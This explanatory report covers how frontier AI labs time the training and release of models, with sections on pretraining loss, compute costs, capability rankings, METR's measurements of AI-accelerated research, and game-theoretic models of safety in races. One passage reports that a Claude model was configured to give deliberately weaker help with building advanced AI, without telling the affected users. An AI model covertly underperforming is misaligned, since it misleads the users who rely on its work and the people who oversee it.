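# How rival AI labs time the training and release of frontier models, and what the race does to safety and policy

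## What pretraining is and why labs compete over it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached at the time. Only a few companies build them. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese firms are some months behind. These companies release new models within weeks or months of one another, and each considers its rivals when deciding when to start training, when to launch and how much to disclose. Critics expect this race to push safety work aside, because a company that spends another month testing may fall behind. Some of the companies answer that a careful developer at the front sets a standard the others then have to meet. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what a company commits to when it trains a model and how the time is spent.

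### How a company makes a model

Pretraining starts with data. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Anthropic filtered this data and removed duplicates before training.

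Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, runs a network of initially random numbers over trillions of words of such material. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more likely. The network learns grammar, chemistry and Python to the extent that they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. The result is a base model, which continues text very well but follows instructions badly.

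Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. The part that has grown most is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that RL now improves as regularly as pretraining does, with each doubling of training time bringing roughly the same gain. Developers use similar methods for safety, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow a written account of how it should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

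Anthropic's staff test snapshots of a model taken at several points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself and also gave some versions to outside evaluators. The results help Anthropic judge whether a model has reached thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, use or release. One threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not, because the model's original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor.

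The company's own employees are then usually the first to use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this internal deployment, as well as results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Public release also tends to come in steps, so a model's "release date" can mean several different days. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, opened the model to a limited set of organizations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers within days. Anthropic released one set of weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

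### Loss and perplexity

Developers need some way of telling how good a base model is before post-training has taught it to do anything in particular. The usual yardstick is pretraining loss: the average error in predicting held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe. Look up the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average:

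loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^loss. Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

| Correct token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.768 |

The perplexity is e^0.768, or about 2.15. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the second probability had been 0.01 instead of 0.25, the loss would have been 1.84 and the perplexity 6.3.

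Loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy, depends on the text being predicted. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, for example, and OpenAI measured the 13 loss values it published in November 2026 on its own code, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss also depends on how a company splits text into tokens, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder guesses. This is one reason scores from different companies compare poorly, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. A high loss also doesn't always mean a weak model. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be brilliant, as Ivanov remarks in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

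### Why the base model matters, and why replacing it is slow

In Raschka's account, which is a good first approximation, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to a job. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing most other methods as "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

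There is decent evidence for some version of this. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow dataset of fiction, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, which learned from a broad range of internet text, could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a crude form of linear regression, though nobody had trained it to. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from 130 pretraining experiments at Apple, with models scored on twelve benchmarks. When the ratio of data to model size was held fixed, accuracy Q depended on the computing budget C according to a simple law, −log Q = A/C^α, where A and α differ by benchmark. Fitted on the smaller runs, the law predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the budget to within about two percentage points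 on average. Those models were small by frontier standards, with at most 17 billion parameters, and were not trained with RL.

Better base models seem to account for about half of recent progress. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among models with equally good bases, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov does not know whether this holds for closed frontier models. OpenAI's history suggests that the base's share can fall much lower for years at a time. By the company's published figures, its base models barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while its products improved a great deal. By then some people in the field thought further pretraining would bring little improvement, and Fortune (2025) reported their surprise when Google credited it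 with part of the gains in Gemini 3 Pro.

Pretraining is harder to redo than the later stages of training. A developer fixes the size of the network, its design and most of its data at the outset, and a major change to any of them means starting again from random numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate the job would take one chip about 5,200 years, or 50,000 chips between five and six weeks, during which those chips could not serve customers or run other experiments. Post-training and testing take additional time. Most launches are therefore updates, made by further training an old base, and companies only occasionally take the risk of training the new base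 that a new model generation needs.

### The competitors

Comparing the companies requires a common scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The widest comparison dates from the middle of 2026:

| Developer | A leading model at the time | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
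| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 |

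The top score has risen a lot since then. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter scoreboard of the two leaders, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as level at about 174. A month earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) called Google's closest to the frontier since February. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes as an impressive improvement but still overrated.

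Small gaps on this scale deserve little weight. Ivanov cites an Epoch trend of 16.6 points a year for the frontier, so one point represents about three weeks of progress. The uncertainty in a single model's score is far wider than one point, and for GPT-5.5 Pro it ran from 158 to 170. Leads are also short. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

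Computing power has not determined how the models rank. Epoch's equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Chinese companies work with less computing power, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a seventh of GPT-5's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Several of these firms publish their models' weights, and by Epoch AI's count the best open-weight models of 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese firms are much further behind in revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

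### What a lead brings

The most obvious reward is money. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. By November 2026 it was running at an annual rate of $81 billion, against about $70 billion for OpenAI, according to Parekh's figures. The two companies' top models carried the same list price, so quality was a main way to win customers. Investors value each company at around $1.2 trillion. The two have also committed to spending about $895 billion and $750 billion on computing. They are counting on sales growth to pay for it, and a company that slipped to third place would still owe the money.

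The commercial value of a lead of a few weeks is less clear. Amodei says large enterprises adopt a new product many months after individual developers and start-ups do, so the ranking may change before a big customer finishes its legal review. A top rank on the index is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

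Recruits and political influence are harder to measure. Researchers who want to work on the strongest model with the most chips have few employers to choose from, and governments listen to leading companies about how to measure and limit such models. Pachocki's essay, for example, proposes OpenAI's own preferred metric as a basis for safety standards across the industry.

Even a short lead could matter if a stronger model speeds up the research behind its successor, because the lead can then grow instead of shrinking. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model "High" for AI self-improvement in its system card. Anthropic was more reserved about Mythos 5.1, in which it saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress due to AI. But its conduct suggests that it takes the prospect seriously. When Anthropic released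 Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had set the model to give deliberately weaker help with building highly capable AI, such as designing a pretraining pipeline, and did not notify affected users. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes the episode. Anthropic later changed the policy.

### Three things to race for

A lab can be "ahead" in having the strongest internal model, having the strongest model available to the public, or being generally seen as the leader. The help a lab gets from AI in its research depends on its internal model, while its sales depend mostly on its public one. Investors, recruits and officials seldom run benchmarks themselves, so they have to rely largely on the general impression of who leads.

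A lab's internal models differ from its public ones because testing and release take time. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) relays an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. It also relays a sighting of an unreleased Claude that scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. These scores are evidently not on Epoch's scale, where Fable 5.2 scores about 174. A lab can also choose to withhold a model. Anthropic judged the jump in capability of Claude Mythos Preview so large that it kept the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

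Which public model is strongest depends on the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a buyer who wanted a model for programming had reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

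OpenAI's launch announcement included none of that nuance and called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), published the same day. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) compared the number of likes each launch received on social media and found OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for the first time. It ended with "Your move, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind", using the newer name for xAI.

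## How labs decide when to train and when to release

### Chips first, then experiments

Labs usually plan a new base model around a data center. OpenAI began preparing GPT-4.5 about two years ahead, mainly because it expected to get a much larger cluster of chips, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, an account of a discussion among the people who built the model.

Developers add chips about as fast as they can get them. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this took OpenAI from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to about 1.7 million, roughly quadrupling its computing power each year. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over a million. It has since agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which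 adds about 300,000 more, in a deal that also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. It is odd for a lab in a race to rent a competitor chips that it could have used to train its own models.

While they wait for the cluster, researchers decide how to build and train the model. They train small models to test changes to the network's design, the data and the training procedure, and keep the changes that lower the loss for the same amount of computing. The GPT-4.5 team mainly judged changes by the loss on held-out internal material such as OpenAI's own code, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Small runs can miss problems that appear at full scale. During GPT-4.5's full-scale training, a rare bug in a routine that adds up numbers corrupted calculations without producing an error message, and engineers spent a long time tracking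 it down.

### Where the computing goes

This exploration costs far more than the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The estimate rests partly on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, and estimates what each company spent on the final runs behind its released models.

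| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%. The companies spent the rest of their budgets on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released.

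Anthropic's split of computing spending between R&D and serving customers in 2026 looks similar to OpenAI's in 2024. Its computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone and finds that OpenAI's spending triples each year.

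Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one week of July 2026, while research done by AI itself used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic published the figures with a proposal that all frontier labs report similar ones. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. No outsider has confirmed the 6% figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through METR's visit.

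Final training runs take a small share of a lab's budget, and experiments take most of it. A lab that postpones its large run can therefore use the chips for experiments instead of leaving them idle. A rival that learns what worked can skip much of that experimentation, so a lab has reason to hide its training recipe even after it releases the model.

### How long a run takes, and the case for waiting

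The length of a run follows from three numbers:

time = total operations / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 100,000 H100s that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $139 million.

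Real runs tend to take longer. In the example, each chip achieves about 40% of its theoretical maximum, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining at the Chinese companies. At those rates, the same run would take 33 to 78 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

A developer fixes most of the training recipe at the outset, so starting later means a better recipe. An older rule of thumb is that training efficiency triples each year, so a given result takes a third of the operations a year later. Anthropic has announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run. At that rate, waiting six weeks improves efficiency by a factor of 3^(42/365), or about 1.13, so the same chips running for the same number of days do the work of 13% more chips.

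A yearly tripling of efficiency is probably too low an estimate for 2026. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute is growing at its old rate while the product grows twice as fast, efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Because these rates compound, a yearly tripling would become a yearly increase of 9 times (3²) to 27 times (3³).

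| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Gain from waiting six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older rule of thumb | 13% |
| 9-fold | Twice as fast | 29% |
| 27-fold | Three times as fast | 46% |

The last two rows extrapolate from a single company's results to a quantity that METR's public figures don't give. A 27-fold gain in a year would be extraordinary, so 29% seems the safer number to use. New chips add to the gain. If a lab's computing power quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has, it grows by an average of 17% every six weeks, although in practice it arrives in large blocks when a new building opens.

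Waiting delivers the same model sooner only if the training run is long. With a 29% better recipe, the 29-day run would take about 22 days, so a lab that waited six weeks would finish five weeks later than one that started at once. If efficiency and hardware together improve at a continuous rate r, each day of delay shortens a run of length L by r × L days, so waiting brings the finish forward only if L is longer than 1/r. If efficiency triples and hardware quadruples each year, r is ln 12, or about 2.5 a year, and the threshold is 147 days. If efficiency instead improves 9-fold a year, the threshold falls to 102 days. GPT-4.5's run was probably near these limits, and a developer that wanted a much bigger model would do better to wait for more chips than to train for a year.

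For shorter runs, a lab that waits gets a better model later. Waiting another six weeks would bring the same gain again, so efficiency alone can't determine when to start. Labs usually decide based on when the cluster arrives, how old their current base model is, or what competitors are about to do.

### RL and the choice of a launch date

OpenAI's work on GPT-5 is an example of competitors determining when a lab trains and releases a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and could have built GPT-5 on that base or a bigger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why it probably used a smaller one. Until September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more computing on pretraining than on post-training, which is all the training that follows. New reinforcement learning methods, which taught models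 to reason at length before answering, then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

Applying reinforcement learning to a base model as large as GPT-4.5 would have produced a stronger model, but it would have required more experiments, training tasks and time. OpenAI didn't have that time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and people had been expecting GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. So OpenAI pushed reinforcement learning as far as it could on a smaller model and launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

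If Epoch AI is right, competition changed which model OpenAI trained as well as when it launched. But Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company. OpenAI may have chosen a smaller model just because it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a small one to imitate it.

RL also makes the launch date flexible. A pretraining run follows a plan with a fixed end, but RL can continue for as long as scores keep rising, and a lab can stop it at almost any point and have a model it can sell. Once the lab has a good snapshot, safety testing is the main step left before release, and a lab in a hurry can start testing earlier, run several tests at once or test less. The lab also needs enough chips to serve the new model's customers. Chips have been scarce in 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip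 rose by about 30%.

### How often models come out, and why launches cluster

OpenAI released at least six leading models in the fifteen months to November 2026: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. That is one every three months on average, or more often if minor releases count. Anthropic released models at least as often between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Both companies mostly released updates to existing base models.

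Launches also bunch together. Epoch AI ranked the leading models from nine developers in mid-2026, and five of those models had come out in April. Google's Gemini 3 and rival models had come out close together in November and December 2025.

Labs can often respond quickly to a rival's launch because they already have a model almost ready. Their internal models run ahead of their public ones, so a company that wants to launch next week may need only to finish testing and write the announcement. A finished model also loses its advantage the longer a lab holds it back, because competing models keep improving. A rival's launch adds to the pressure to release. If the rival's new model is weaker, the lab can take first place at once by releasing its own. If the rival's is stronger, customers may begin to leave, and an early launch at least gives them a reason to wait.

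A lab can respond to a rival quickly and fairly cheaply by releasing a minor version, which it makes by continuing reinforcement learning (RL) on a base model it already has. This avoids the months and the risk of another pretraining run, but it is getting more expensive. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months in 2025, and warned that tripling it would soon cost nearly as much as tripling the entire training budget.

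The best-known same-day release came on February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Training and testing a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so both companies must have had theirs ready. The shared date is weaker evidence that either company was responding to the other. If two companies each launched one model a month on a randomly chosen weekday, their launches would fall on the same day 12 × 12 / 260, or 0.55, times a year, about once every two years. With a launch every two months, it would happen about once in seven years. A single match could therefore easily be luck, and a case for deliberate timing would need either a series of matches or some knowledge of the companies' plans.

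The February models show how little a minor version can add on some measures. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its estimate was 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, released two months later, against about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Estimates at these lengths are very uncertain, and programmers may well have noticed improvements that the measure misses. But OpenAI would not have launched GPT-5.3-Codex that day if it had been waiting for a clear gain on this test.

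### Faster progress and the value of a lead

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether AI is already speeding up the work on its successors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

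METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

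Including internal models made some difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that public models alone were still consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including other developers' models made more difference, cutting the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

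METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Researchers at Anthropic said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but they saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

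Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much help the researchers must be getting. In the model, progress in efficiency depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing for experiments, so it grows with the square root of each. To double it without more computing, a lab needs four times the labor, and to triple it, nine times. Cotra raises the ninefold figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. The estimate depends on the assumed equal weights, and a lab limited mainly by computing would need a much larger boost to labor for the same effect.

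The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition between labs therefore limits what outsiders can learn about how fast they are moving. METR was still able to publish its disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

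Benchmarks may also overstate what AI contributes to real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, it finds that the length of task a model should complete 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. This comparison concerns the level of ability on messy work, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate of the rate of improvement on tidy tasks. But it makes it risky to assume that when ability on tidy tasks doubles, ability on messy work doubles too.

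If METR is right about the rate, the effect on a lab's lead depends on whether its rivals are speeding up too. Suppose two labs are level and the frontier normally gains 16.6 index points a year. If only one lab doubles its pace, it is 8.3 points ahead after six months, and the slower lab needs another six months to reach the same score. If the faster lab moves at only 1.3 times the normal pace, METR's low figure, the gap is 2.5 points, or under two months' work for the slower lab. If both labs double their pace, a two-month lead is still two months but is worth 5.5 points instead of 2.8.

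The public scores look more like the case in which both speed up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were level in mid-2026 and again in November. There are only a few scores, with wide margins of error, and they exclude both companies' internal models, but they don't show Anthropic pulling away. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration across the field on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which every leading developer builds.

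When AI accelerates research, a lab has more reason to delay training and also more reason to start sooner. Waiting six weeks improves its training recipe by perhaps 29%, compared with 13% without the acceleration. But the lab also loses more by waiting, because the new model would have been helping with the research, and a rival that didn't wait has its own new model's help in the meantime. How much this matters depends partly on how well a lab keeps its secrets. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and even without such methods, a competitor gains something from learning that a result is possible. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models' capabilities were likely to be widely available in less than a year.

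## What formal models of races predict about safety and disclosure

A lab that delays a training run gets a better recipe but gives its rivals time to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have studied versions of this dilemma for years, and much of their work on AI extends or disputes a short model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

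In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

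Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader picks safety s, the second team can overtake only by picking a level below s − D, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

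The leader picks the highest level of safety that won't provoke a challenge, which is s = D/e, or s = 1 if D is larger than e.

When the leader's capability lead is D = 0.2 and the enmity between teams is e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, it chooses s = 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. In the second case, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the other team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25, so the other team would overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, s = D/e.

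The lead D is measured in units of safety. At D = 0.2, the second team has to give up 0.2 more safety than the leader to catch up, so benchmark scores don't give D directly. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were level in November 2026, which suggests a D close to zero, where the formula predicts almost no safety. Both companies test their models and restrict some dangerous uses, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong for them. The most doubtful assumption is that there is one race with one winner. Since GPT-4, no lead has lasted much longer than three months, and none has ended the competition.

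### When knowing about rivals adds to the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. Each team's capability falls anywhere between 0 and μ with equal likelihood, and a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If none of the n teams knows any capability, even its own, they all pick s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it picks s = c/(en − e + 1). Both formulas stop at 1. Three sets of values give these chances of disaster:

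| What the teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how capable it is or how capable its rivals are can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Full information is therefore the most dangerous case when enmity and μ are both high, but it can be safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity and μ is low, as in the middle column.

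Adding teams increases the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows the capability of all the others. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are many competitors. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

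*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model of two rival states, a side with a score lead of k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice becomes D/e again. At lower values of m, both sides cut fewer corners because they gain less by doing so. In the paper's plotted example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6.

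For AI labs, m is probably low in the contest for customers, where a slightly better model wins some business and may lose it again a few months later. But m would be much higher if AI sped up research so much that a small lead kept growing. Publishing capabilities may therefore become riskier as AI takes over more of the research.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the cold war. The United States gave its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then launched its own satellite within about four months. The Soviet Union also exaggerated its missile arsenal, apparently hoping the Americans would give up, but the Americans built missiles faster. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The examples are hand-picked, but in both cases news of a rival's progress, true or false, made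 the other side speed up.

Experiments with volunteers suggest that the temptation to take risks is strongest for whoever is behind. Domingos and Han designed a game in which two players choose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5 (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026, reproduces the rules). The race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe step adds to the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose unsafe steps more often, and that players also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team that is far enough behind lets the leader win safely. This may be because players in the game risk only their own winnings, and a player who is behind has little to lose.

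*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard holds off on risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. If the rivals are highly hostile, the laggard may take the risk before then.

### What a safety warning gives away

When a lab warns that its new model can find serious software vulnerabilities, competitors learn that such a model exists, even if the lab publishes no benchmarks. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem, with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as the motivating example.

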